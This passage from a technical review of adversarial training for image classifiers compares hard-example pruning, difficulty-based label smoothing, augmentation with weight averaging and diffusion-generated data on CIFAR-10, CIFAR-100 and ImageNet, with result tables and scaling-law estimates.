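The accuracies below follow from the model's formulas with η = 2, β = 0.25, ε = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Test examples | No hard examples in training | One for every four normal | As many as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, unattacked | 96.3% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
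| Normal, attacked | 81.2% | 81.1% | 78.6% |
| Hard, unattacked | 50.0% | 52.7% | 65.2% |
| Hard, attacked | 50.0% | 47.3% | 34.8% |

Robust accuracy falls on both normal and hard examples, but most of the drop is on the hard ones, where the classifier does worse than guessing. Clean accuracy falls on normal examples and rises on hard ones. Lee and colleagues show that clean accuracy rises overall as long as n³ ≤ βm³, so the model also predicts that removing hard examples will usually lower it.

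Reducing the weight of the robust feature can change accuracy on normal examples only if the bias b is nonzero, because otherwise the sign of the output stays the same. The proof therefore assumes a nonzero bias, although the two classes are mirror images and training has no obvious reason to produce one. It also assumes that the attacker can't create a feature that an example lacks. The model clearly illustrates how memorization could do harm, but it is weak evidence that difficult images make a real network worse on ordinary ones.

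### Leaving images out

The simplest remedy is pruning, which removes the hardest images from the training set. Lee and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, then removed the hardest 10% of images for the last 20. Robust accuracy, measured with A³ (adaptive auto attack), rose from 51.80% to 52.56%. A³ adapts its random starting points and is meant to be as reliable as AutoAttack but faster.

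EasyCore, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, removes far more images. It ranks them by AIGN, the difficulty score based on pixel gradients, and keeps only a chosen share with the lowest scores. Its main purpose is to save computation by training on a small part of the dataset.

Its largest reported gain, seven points on CIFAR-100, comes from ordinary training and a test with an attack budget of 8/2550, a tenth of the usual size. Ramesh and colleagues also tested it in adversarial training, using TRADES on a ResNet-18 and the usual budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies under PGD-20:

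| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, easiest | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.41% | 23.83% | 11.94% | 7.04% |
| 20% | 38.71% | 36.27% | 19.90% | 14.05% |
| 40% | 44.50% | 42.46% | 23.52% | 19.15% |
| 60% | 48.01% | 46.27% | 25.53% | 22.40% |

Easy images are the better choice when a network can train on only part of the data. They also gave higher clean accuracy in most cases, including by 1.4 points with 60% of CIFAR-10. But on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with 40% of the images, the easiest ones gave 51.66% and random ones 52.76%.

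The comparison doesn't include training on the full dataset, so it can't show that leaving images out makes a network more robust. Accuracy was still rising when the share of easy images went from 40% to 60%, which suggests that at least some of the harder images are useful.

### The problem of where to cut

Lee and colleagues object to pruning because nobody knows in advance how many images to remove. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, removing up to about 20% helped and removing more hurt, but the best share to remove depended on the attack budget. At a budget of 2/255, removing even 10% lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%.

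Pruning also reduces clean accuracy, as the toy model predicts. Removing 10% of CIFAR-10 lowered it from 87.19% to 86.44% with plain adversarial training and from 85.66% to 84.07% with TRADES.

The losses are also uneven across classes, because the difficult images in CIFAR-10 are mostly birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. When Lee and colleagues removed the same number of images from every class, robust accuracy with TRADES rose by only 0.14 points, compared with 0.56 when they ignored class. Part of the benefit of pruning may therefore come from changing the balance between classes.

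Liu and colleagues found that adding more difficult images could still help if training stopped early. They concluded that training should use these images adaptively instead of leaving them out altogether.

### Lower weights and softer labels

One adaptive method gives difficult images less weight in the loss. Liu and colleagues weight each image by the probability the network assigns to its correct class under attack. They tried this on a Wide ResNet-34 in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using very few attack steps. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.48% to 46.15%.

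Changing the labels worked better. For each image, they keep a running average t̃ of the network's own predictions under attack and mix it with the true label:

$$t = \beta\, y + (1-\beta)\, \tilde{t}$$

β sets the true label's share of the training target. If the network keeps predicting that an ambiguous cat is partly a dog, the target moves toward that mixture and becomes easier to fit. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 51.17%, about the same as the best earlier fast method in the comparison, with less than a quarter of the computation.

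The weighting did not carry over to standard adversarial training. When Lee and colleagues ran the published code, clean accuracy fell from 86.75% to 25.91%. Adaptive labels still raised accuracy under A³ from 51.81% to 52.87%.

Other researchers have put more emphasis on vulnerable images, with some success. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) adds a penalty for the difference between a network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. It multiplies the penalty by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class under attack, so an image with p = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one with p = 0.9. This approach is partly compatible with softening. The penalty pulls the attacked prediction toward the network's own clean prediction, which may be uncertain or wrong for a difficult image, so it doesn't force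 the network to memorize the label. One version of the method also uses the early-stopped attack from friendly adversarial training.

### Difficulty proportional label smoothing

Ordinary label smoothing takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others. When Lee and colleagues applied it only to the most difficult images, robust accuracy rose about as much as it did with pruning, and clean accuracy fell less. Applying it to the easiest images lowered robust accuracy. But choosing which images to smooth still required a cut-off.

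Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), smooths every label according to the image's difficulty. For the first 90 of 110 epochs, it counts how often the network misclassifies the clean version of each image. It rescales these counts to a score s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the most difficult. The correct class of image i then gets a probability of

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\, s_i$$

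and each of the other C − 1 classes gets (1 − λᵢ)/(C − 1). The setting λ is the probability left for the correct class of the most difficult image.

With λ = 0.5, the value used for CIFAR-10, and counts that run from 0 to 90, the labels would be:

| Image | Epochs misclassified | Score s | Correct class | Each of the nine other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
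| Slightly unusual truck | 9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| Ambiguous, half-hidden cat | 90 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.056 |

The softer label limits how confident the network becomes about the cat image. Training with an ordinary label keeps raising the network's confidence toward 100%, but with the softened label, the loss is lowest at 50% and increases above that.

Lee and colleagues also present a theorem that the best smoothing is proportional to difficulty, but their proof doesn't establish this. It minimizes an expression that is linear in the λᵢ, with each λᵢ limited to between 0.5 and 1. Such a problem has its solution at the limits, so some images would keep their full label and the rest would get an uninformative one. This is a cut-off again, so support for a sliding scale has to come from the experiments.

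### How well smoothing works

Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under A³, for a Wide ResNet-28-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Uniform smoothing has about the same average strength as DPLS in most rows but applies equally to every image.

| Dataset and training method | No remedy | Pruning 10% | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 87.19 / 51.80 | 86.44 / 52.56 | 86.96 / 51.99 | 87.13 / 54.03 |
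| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.66 / 54.08 | 84.07 / 54.64 | 86.32 / 54.02 | 85.36 / 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 62.88 / 27.36 | 62.28 / 28.05 | 63.02 / 27.67 | 62.95 / 29.33 |
| SVHN, plain | 92.96 / 35.20 | 92.68 / 40.87 | 92.65 / 38.44 | 92.94 / 42.01 |
| STL-10, plain | 66.95 / 33.12 | 66.75 / 33.15 | 66.90 / 32.05 | 66.16 / 34.75 |

DPLS is the most robust method in every row, and in most rows it loses little or no clean accuracy. The comparison with uniform smoothing is the most informative because it suggests that the gain comes from treating difficult images differently, not from soft labels in general. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 3.5 points for the five difficult classes and by 1.0 point for the five easy ones.

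The SVHN result needs more caution. DPLS appeared to raise accuracy under PGD by almost 24 points, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but the gain under A³ was 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed labels seem to have made the gradients less useful to PGD. The baseline was also weak. With TRADES, the baseline reached 47.46% under A³, and DPLS added only 1.6 points.

DPLS yields smaller gains when combined with other strong methods. It raised accuracy under A³ from 55.54% to 56.09% with adversarial weight perturbation, and from 57.26% to 57.81% in training with a million generated images. Both gains are about half a point, which is roughly the variation between runs that Li and Spratling found on other networks.

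DPLS only partly addresses the objections to pruning. It needs no cut-off, but someone still has to choose λ, and Lee and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the dataset and training method. Robust accuracy is fairly insensitive to this choice. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, every value tried in that range raised it by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Strong smoothing lowers clean accuracy, however, which fell to 85.20% at λ = 0.1, where the most difficult image's label gives every class the same probability.

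The choice of difficulty score matters, even though the scores rank images very similarly. Counting errors raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points, while using the average cross-entropy loss raised it by 0.9. The rescaling may explain the difference, because a few images with extremely high losses would push all the other scores toward 0 and leave most labels almost unsmoothed, whereas an error count can't exceed the number of epochs.

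### Adjusting the attack and the label together

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, adjust both attack strength and labels for each image. They train with single-step attacks, which can cause catastrophic overfitting, where the network still resists the training attack but suddenly fails against almost all stronger ones. Raising the attack budget to 16/255 for the quarter of each batch where the network was least confident in the correct class made this failure more likely. The same increase caused no problems for the most confident quarter.

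Their method ranks the 128 images in a batch by confidence and sets the budget of the image with rank r to

$$\epsilon_r = \tfrac{8}{255} + \tfrac{2}{255}\big[\tanh(r-8) - \tanh(120-r)\big]$$

With ranks counted from the least confident image, this gives about 4/255 to the lowest eight, 12/255 to the highest eight and 8/255 to nearly everything between. (The paper describes the ranks as running the other way, which would give the least confident images the largest budget.)

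The method changes labels in a different direction from DPLS. All labels start slightly smoothed, but if the network misclassifies an attacked image, the method raises the target for the correct class and lowers the target for the most likely wrong class. It therefore softens the attack on difficult images but strengthens their labels, so its results can't count as support for label smoothing.

An experiment that changed only the attack's budget is more relevant. Zhao and colleagues lowered it to 4/255 for the 1/32 of each batch (four images) on which the model was least confident. This slightly improved accuracy, by 1.06 points on clean images, 0.47 under PGD and 0.41 under C&W, an attack that targets the margin between the correct class and its closest rival.

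The complete method clearly outperforms TDAT, the earlier fast method it builds on, under PGD but not under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method's best checkpoint reached 60.44% accuracy under PGD-10, against 56.36% for TDAT. Under AutoAttack, the two scored 48.08% and 48.06%. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues report 26.54% for their method under AutoAttack and 26.61% for TDAT.

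## The view that more images matter more than designed augmentation

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so in 200 epochs a network trains on each one 200 times. Some researchers therefore attribute robust overfitting to a shortage of data. A cropped or recolored photo of a truck still shows the same truck, while a new photo adds a different one. If this view is right, people should spend less effort tuning the hardness of augmentation and more finding or generating images.

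Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 extra photos, drawn from a large web collection and labelled by another classifier. Without the extra photos, robust accuracy under PGD-40 began to fall soon after they cut the learning rate. Adding the photos eliminated this decline.

### Why weight averaging makes augmentation work

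The same study also made the best case for ordinary augmentation at the time. Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with weight averaging, updating the averaged weights θ′ after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs at their batch size. These are their results for Wide ResNet-28-10, trained with TRADES and tested with a mixture of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks and a third attack that targets each wrong class:

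| Augmentation | Robust accuracy, final weights | Robust accuracy, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix does three points better than plain crops when training uses weight averaging, but slightly worse when it doesn't. Earlier studies that tested augmentation alone therefore missed most of its benefit.

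Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, in which several networks vote. Snapshots of one network from different points in training make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. In a CutMix run, they compared three snapshots with nearly equal robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right.

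An ensemble works well only if all its members are good. With plain crops, robust accuracy falls late in training, so the average includes worse and worse snapshots. Robust accuracy stays level with CutMix. The best values of τ support this explanation. Longer averaging always helped with CutMix, but the best τ for plain crops was 0.9925, which covers only about 130 steps.

They also averaged the predictions of two separately trained networks, which gained 3.8 points with CutMix and 1.25 with plain crops. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the single network used as the baseline for plain crops seems to have averaged weights. Compared with the result without weight averaging, the gain with plain crops would be 2.0 points.

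CutMix is one of several methods that cover or replace part of an image and leave the rest intact. Rebuffi and colleagues tested four such methods, and all clearly beat plain crops, while Mixup, which blends whole images, gained only 0.9 points. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which change about 40% of the image. Mixup worked best when the blended image stayed close to one of the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail such as edges and textures, which robust networks need. They also found that Posterize and Invert, which alter such detail everywhere, did harm. So the kind of change matters as well as its size, and a single hardness score can't capture that.

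CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points on a ResNet-18 and by about three points or more on every Wide ResNet tested. The largest, a Wide ResNet-70-16, reached 60.07%, a record at the time for training without outside images. The ResNet-18 also lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, while the Wide ResNets gained between one and two. This fits Li and Spratling's claim that larger networks can handle harder augmentation.

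Later experiments confirm that CutMix and weight averaging work well together. Li and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 with weight averaging and measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 54.29% with plain crops, 56.03% with CutMix and 56.67% with AROID. When they trained with AROID and weight averaging for 400 epochs, adding CutMix left the best checkpoint at 57.3% but reduced the late decline in accuracy from 2.3 points to 0.2.

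### Images from generators

The 500,000 extra photos came from outside CIFAR-10, which makes the comparison with augmentation somewhat unfair. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* by training generative models only on the original training set and adding the generated images to the training data. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 66.10%, six points above the CutMix record from the same year and higher than most earlier results with outside photos.

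A generator trained on 50,000 images learns about trucks and cats only from those images. In this sense, the images it generates are a kind of augmentation, but one that recombines what the generator has learned from the whole dataset instead of distorting one image at a time. Even unrealistic images can help. Gowal and colleagues found that adding random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution could also improve robustness.

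Better generators led to further gains. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model that makes more realistic images in about 20 steps. The resulting classifiers reached robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The previous best on CIFAR-100 was eight points lower.

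Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list results that show how accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with the number of generated images. All but the first row use the recipe of Wang and colleagues:

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
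| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first million images add about eight points. None of the augmentations discussed so far improved on plain flips and crops by that much at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10. Those images also raise clean accuracy by more than six points, whereas hard augmentation often lowers it. The later rows also use longer training, and the last row uses a network with more than seven times as many parameters, so the number of images doesn't account for all of the improvement. But longer training helps here only because there are enough images, since it usually makes a network less robust without extra ones.

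### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the limits of this approach. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and the networks saw almost every image only once. They also used seven generator settings to vary image quality, which they measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. The seven settings had FID scores from 35.54 to 1.65.

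They fitted the test loss with a formula. With their estimated constants, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so neither a larger network nor more images can reduce it.

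A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy under PGD-40, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The two formulas give these predictions:

| Parameters | Images | FID | Loss | Robust accuracy (PGD-40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 5 million | 1.65 | 0.84 | 63% |
| 366 million | 50 million | 1.65 | 0.75 | 70% |
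| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.70 | 74% |
| 366 million | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.62 | 79% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The first tenfold increase in images adds about seven points of robust accuracy, and the second adds about four. With the best generator in the study, robust accuracy would level off at about 84% however many images it produced, and reaching 90% would require images with the same statistics as real ones. The benefit of more images therefore depends on their quality, and adding images from a weak generator soon stops helping.

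Bartoldson and colleagues used their results to plan larger runs. Their best network, a Wide ResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It trained on 500 million samples, as many as in 10,000 ordinary epochs of CIFAR-10. The samples included one real image for every seven generated ones, drawn from a pool of 300 million different generated images.

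A network trained only on generated images, each seen once, reached 71.7%, a point above the previous record, which had also used real images. This is strong evidence that adversarial training works well when the network never sees an image twice. In another result, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. Both used the same amount of compute.

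This approach requires a lot of computation. With ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, one training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The record run used more than 10²¹ floating-point operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. They conclude that progress will require better algorithms and network designs.

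### The predicted plateau and human performance

A limit of 90% could be an error in the extrapolation, since the best network is 16 points below it. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. The three classified about 64% correctly on average. Assuming they would also have recognized every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

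Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The perturbation, though limited to 8/255, had made the object unrecognizable or changed its apparent class, for example from horse to dog. Using the answers of the three people and GPT-4, the team judged 727 images invalid for this reason. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The two limits match closely, which is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the images were designed to fool the network, not people. An attack on a different network would also produce different images. The more reliable finding is that some of the predictions still counted as errors on this benchmark are not really mistakes, so neither more images nor better augmentation could remove them.

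### The CIFAR-10 record in 2026

The record Bartoldson and colleagues set in 2024 still stands. RobustBench ranked their network first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first.

Other papers give the record as 75.28%, a figure from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). *MeanSparse* added operators to the same network after training. These remove small variations of the network's internal features around their average, which weakens the effect of a perturbation. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that replaces the operators with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowers accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks this version second. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed it as the most robust, based on AutoAttack alone.

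According to Bunzel, all 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for this attack budget date from 2018 to 2024. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' 2023 network, trained with 50 million generated images, still ranks first on RobustBench. Newer entries may be lacking because larger runs have become too expensive for the small gains they would bring, as the scaling formula implies, but researchers may also have moved on to other problems.

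More images have also narrowed, but not closed, the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. Bunzel reports an average clean accuracy of 87.49% for the 98 models and 93.65% for the ten most robust. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%.

### Using what the generator has learned

Huang and colleagues, in work from February 2026, use a diffusion model for more than making images. To remove noise from a picture, the model has to represent what the picture shows, and they train the classifier to form similar internal features. For each training image, their method does the following:

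1. It adds a small amount of noise to the unattacked image, passes it through a frozen diffusion model and records the activations near the middle of that model.
2. It attacks the image as usual and records the classifier's own features for the attacked version.
3. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the same format as the diffusion model's.
4. The training loss adds a penalty that shrinks as the two sets of features become more alike.

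The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model or the extra network after training, so it runs as fast as before. These are the AutoAttack accuracies, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
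| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer (ViT-B/2) | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | None | 51.62% | 52.95% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Clean accuracy also improved in every row, by 4.6 points in the first. With 50 million generated images, a sixth as many as the record-holding model used, the transformer comes within 1.7 points of the CIFAR-10 record. Its clean accuracy, 95.13%, is higher than that model's.

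On the Wide ResNets, the gain falls from 2.4 points with no generated images to about half a point with 20 million. The generated images and the features come from the same diffusion model, so they probably provide overlapping information, but they are not interchangeable. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that they had trained to classify noisy images. In the test with a million generated images, accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the baseline, so the benefit seems to come from learning to generate images and not just from training on noisy ones.

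### Does augmentation design still pay?

If extra images and augmentation both work by preventing robust overfitting, a network with enough images should gain little from a better augmentation policy. Li and colleagues tested this by training Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with AROID and different kinds of extra data:

| Extra images | Epochs | AutoAttack, flips and crops | AutoAttack, AROID | Gain |
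|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 52.26% | 55.91% | 3.65 |
| 500,000 real | 200 | 57.95% | 61.49% | 3.54 |
| 500,000 real | 400 | 58.73% | 62.60% | 3.87 |
| 50 million generated | 400 | 63.39% | 63.56% | 0.17 |

AROID's gain almost disappears with 50 million generated images. Li and colleagues explain that the extra images have already removed most of the robust overfitting.

This explanation fits the last row better than the two before it. In the experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues, 500,000 extra images eliminated the late decline in robust accuracy, yet AROID's gain is as large with 500,000 extra images as with none. Either the decline persists in Li and colleagues' setup, which uses a different loss and network, or augmentation also helps a network that shows no visible decline. The second is possible because a network can memorize part of its training set and lose some potential robustness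 without its test accuracy falling.

How often each image appears may explain the results better. If an epoch means 50,000 samples, as it does for Bartoldson and colleagues, 400 epochs use 20 million samples. Each of the 500,000 real images would appear about 20 to 40 times, depending on how many samples come from the original training set. Most of the 50 million generated images would never appear, and very few would appear twice. Augmentation makes repeated images less alike, so it adds little when images rarely repeat.

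The experiment can't confirm this, because the last row uses far more extra images than the others and those images are generated instead of real. A run with 500,000 generated images would separate the two effects. Training may also have been too short for harder images to help, since Wang and colleagues trained for up to 2,400 epochs.

One result in the table also favors augmentation. With 500,000 real images, AROID reaches 62.60%, only 0.8 points less than flips and crops with 50 million generated images. It also beats an earlier method that reached 60.27% on the same type of network with 10 million generated images. A good augmentation policy can still help a lot when someone has a moderate number of extra real images or can't generate millions of them.

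The gains from other methods also decline, but less completely. Softening the labels of difficult images, as Lee and colleagues do, still gained about half a point with a million generated images.

### ImageNet and fields without good generators

AROID gained slightly more on ImageNet than it did on CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNet-34-10. Li and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt for 50 epochs with a budget of 4/255 and no extra images:

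| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 71.22% | 36.22% |
| AutoAugment | 70.42% | 37.80% |
| AROID | 71.62% | 40.40% |

AROID gained 4.18 points on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. The figures come from single runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise. A policy designed for ImageNet might gain more, because Li and colleagues lacked the compute to tune the method fully, and its operations don't include CutMix or Mixup, which the best earlier work on ImageNet used as part of its heavy augmentation.

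Li and colleagues doubted that generated images would help as much on ImageNet. They cited a 2023 study by Azizi and colleagues, in which adding more than about 1.2 million generated images made classifiers worse at resolutions of 256 pixels and above, but not at 64 pixels. Large images may be harder to generate well.

Newer results from Huang and colleagues weaken this argument. They added 4 million generated images at 256 pixels to adversarial training on ImageNet, and robust accuracy rose by 4.9 points on ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 on ViT-B/16. These gains are about as large as AROID's. None of these studies combined AROID with generated images on ImageNet, so it is unknown whether the gains would add up or, as on CIFAR-10, mostly cancel out. With only 4 million generated images, most images would still repeat during training, which leaves more room for augmentation to help than on CIFAR-10.

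The case for augmentation is stronger when few training images are available. Rare classes in long-tailed data may have only a few dozen images, too few for a generator to learn much of the variety within a class. Generators for everyday photos are also of little use for hyperspectral scenes. Augmentation has improved robustness on both kinds of data, though not with every method. The studies of generated images discussed here used large collections of ordinary photos and street numbers, so their results may not apply to long-tailed or hyperspectral data.

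### Hardness and diversity of generated images

Someone who can generate unlimited images still has to decide which ones to use, so the questions of how hard and how diverse they should be remain. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the number and quality of images but drew them in random order, without regard to difficulty. Their best generator uses a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, to guide the images toward realism rather than a chosen level of difficulty.

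FID partly measures diversity, because a generator that kept producing the same few realistic trucks would not match the statistics of the real images. But it does not measure how hard an image is for a particular network. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that image quality may not be the main reason these images help. If the generated images are indeed easier, large numbers of fairly easy images have raised robustness more than any hard augmentation has. This would count against the view that a network learns most from the hardest samples, but it fits Li and Spratling's view that high diversity matters and hardness needs a limit.

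In ordinary training, there is good evidence for selecting by difficulty. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, generate new images only for examples that the network learns slowly. Their method has three steps:

1. It trains a network for a few epochs and sorts the training images into two groups by the network's outputs.
2. It selects the group with the higher average loss, which is usually 30% to 40% of the data.
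3. It adds noise to each selected image and has a diffusion model remove it. The result shows much the same object with different incidental detail.

This improved clean accuracy by up to 2.8% and consistently beat generating new versions of every image. Repeating the slow examples more than once made results worse. Nguyen and colleagues explain that repetition also repeats the accidental details of each image, which the network then memorizes, while a generated version keeps the useful features and changes the rest. Adding difficult examples therefore helped only when the added images were also diverse.

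The same choice may not work in adversarial training. Memorization is a bigger problem there, and the examples that a network learns slowly include ambiguous and mislabeled images. When Ramesh and colleagues chose part of CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, the easiest images gave better robust accuracy than random ones. But they were selecting a strictly limited number of real images, and new versions of difficult images might behave differently. A direct test would be to train the same network on equal numbers of easy, random and difficult generated images and compare the results under AutoAttack.

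Images could also be selected after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker PGD-10 attack used in training can make images invalid too, for example by making a horse look partly like a dog. Such an image has a high loss because its label no longer fits, so a method that selects hard samples would tend to pick it. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing these images from training but did not test whether doing so makes a network more robust.

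## Whether easy or hard samples cause robust overfitting

Choosing training images by difficulty would be simpler if researchers agreed on which images do the damage. Yu and colleagues blame robust overfitting on images with a small loss, while Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues blame difficult ones. All three groups ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with the usual attack budget of 8/255, and these were the main results:

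| Study and network | Change to the training images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, PreAct ResNet-18 | Leave out images while their loss is small | Robust overfitting disappears |
| | Leave out images with a large loss from about epoch 100 | Robust overfitting remains |
| Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Train on the 10,000 easiest images only | No robust overfitting |
| | Train on the 10,000 most difficult images only | Training fails, with severe overfitting |
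| Lee and colleagues, Wide ResNet-28-10 | Remove the 10,000 easiest images | Accuracy under A³ falls from 51.80% to 49.71% |
| | Remove the 10,000 most difficult images | Accuracy under A³ rises from 51.80% to 53.36% |

The experiments differ more than the table suggests. Yu and colleagues select images by their current loss, while the other two groups use scores that cover most or all of training. The first four rows describe how robust accuracy changes late in training, but the last two compare best checkpoints, so they measure peak robust accuracy without the later decline.

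### Leaving out images by their current loss

Yu and colleagues first trained PreAct ResNet-18 with attack budgets from 0 to 10/255. Robust overfitting appeared only at the larger budgets. Most attacked training images had a small loss when the budget was small, but when the budget was large, many had a small loss and many others had a large loss.

Either large-loss or small-loss images could cause robust overfitting. Large-loss images are mostly absent when there is no overfitting, so they may be the cause. But small-loss images are also a possible cause, because even a strong attack had failed to make them hard.

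They therefore left out one group at a time, trying several ranges of loss. They excluded small-loss images from the start of training, but large-loss images only from about epoch 100, because excluding them earlier could make training unstable. Robust accuracy no longer declined late in training when they left out small-loss images, but it still clearly declined when they left out large-loss images. The results were the same on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and with the larger Wide ResNet-34-10.

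In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues split the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterward. The second group caused most of the overfitting. They attribute this to the attack having become too weak for the network by then.

### Training on easy or difficult images alone

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s for 200 epochs on 10,000 images each, 1,000 per class. With PGD, the network trained on random images declined late in training, the one trained on the easiest images did not, and the one trained on the hardest images failed to learn. With ordinary training or a one-step attack, networks learned something useful even from the hardest images, and none overfitted severely.

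Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Wide ResNet-28-10 with several attack budgets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under A³:

| Attack budget in training | 10,000 easiest images | 10,000 most difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 78.46 / – | 77.60 / – |
| 2/255 | 75.66 / 62.00 | 45.47 / 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 / 51.51 | 32.17 / 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 / 39.56 | 19.92 / 8.68 |

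In ordinary training, easy and hard images are almost equally useful. But at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network trained on hard images is less accurate under attack than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

Adversarial training works poorly on difficult images alone, but those images might have a different effect when mixed with 40,000 others. Liu and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 and tracked ten groups of images, ordered by difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss on the difficult groups fell fastest, as the error on attacked test images began to rise. The network's last layer of internal features changed in a similar way, becoming stronger for easy images first and for difficult ones later.

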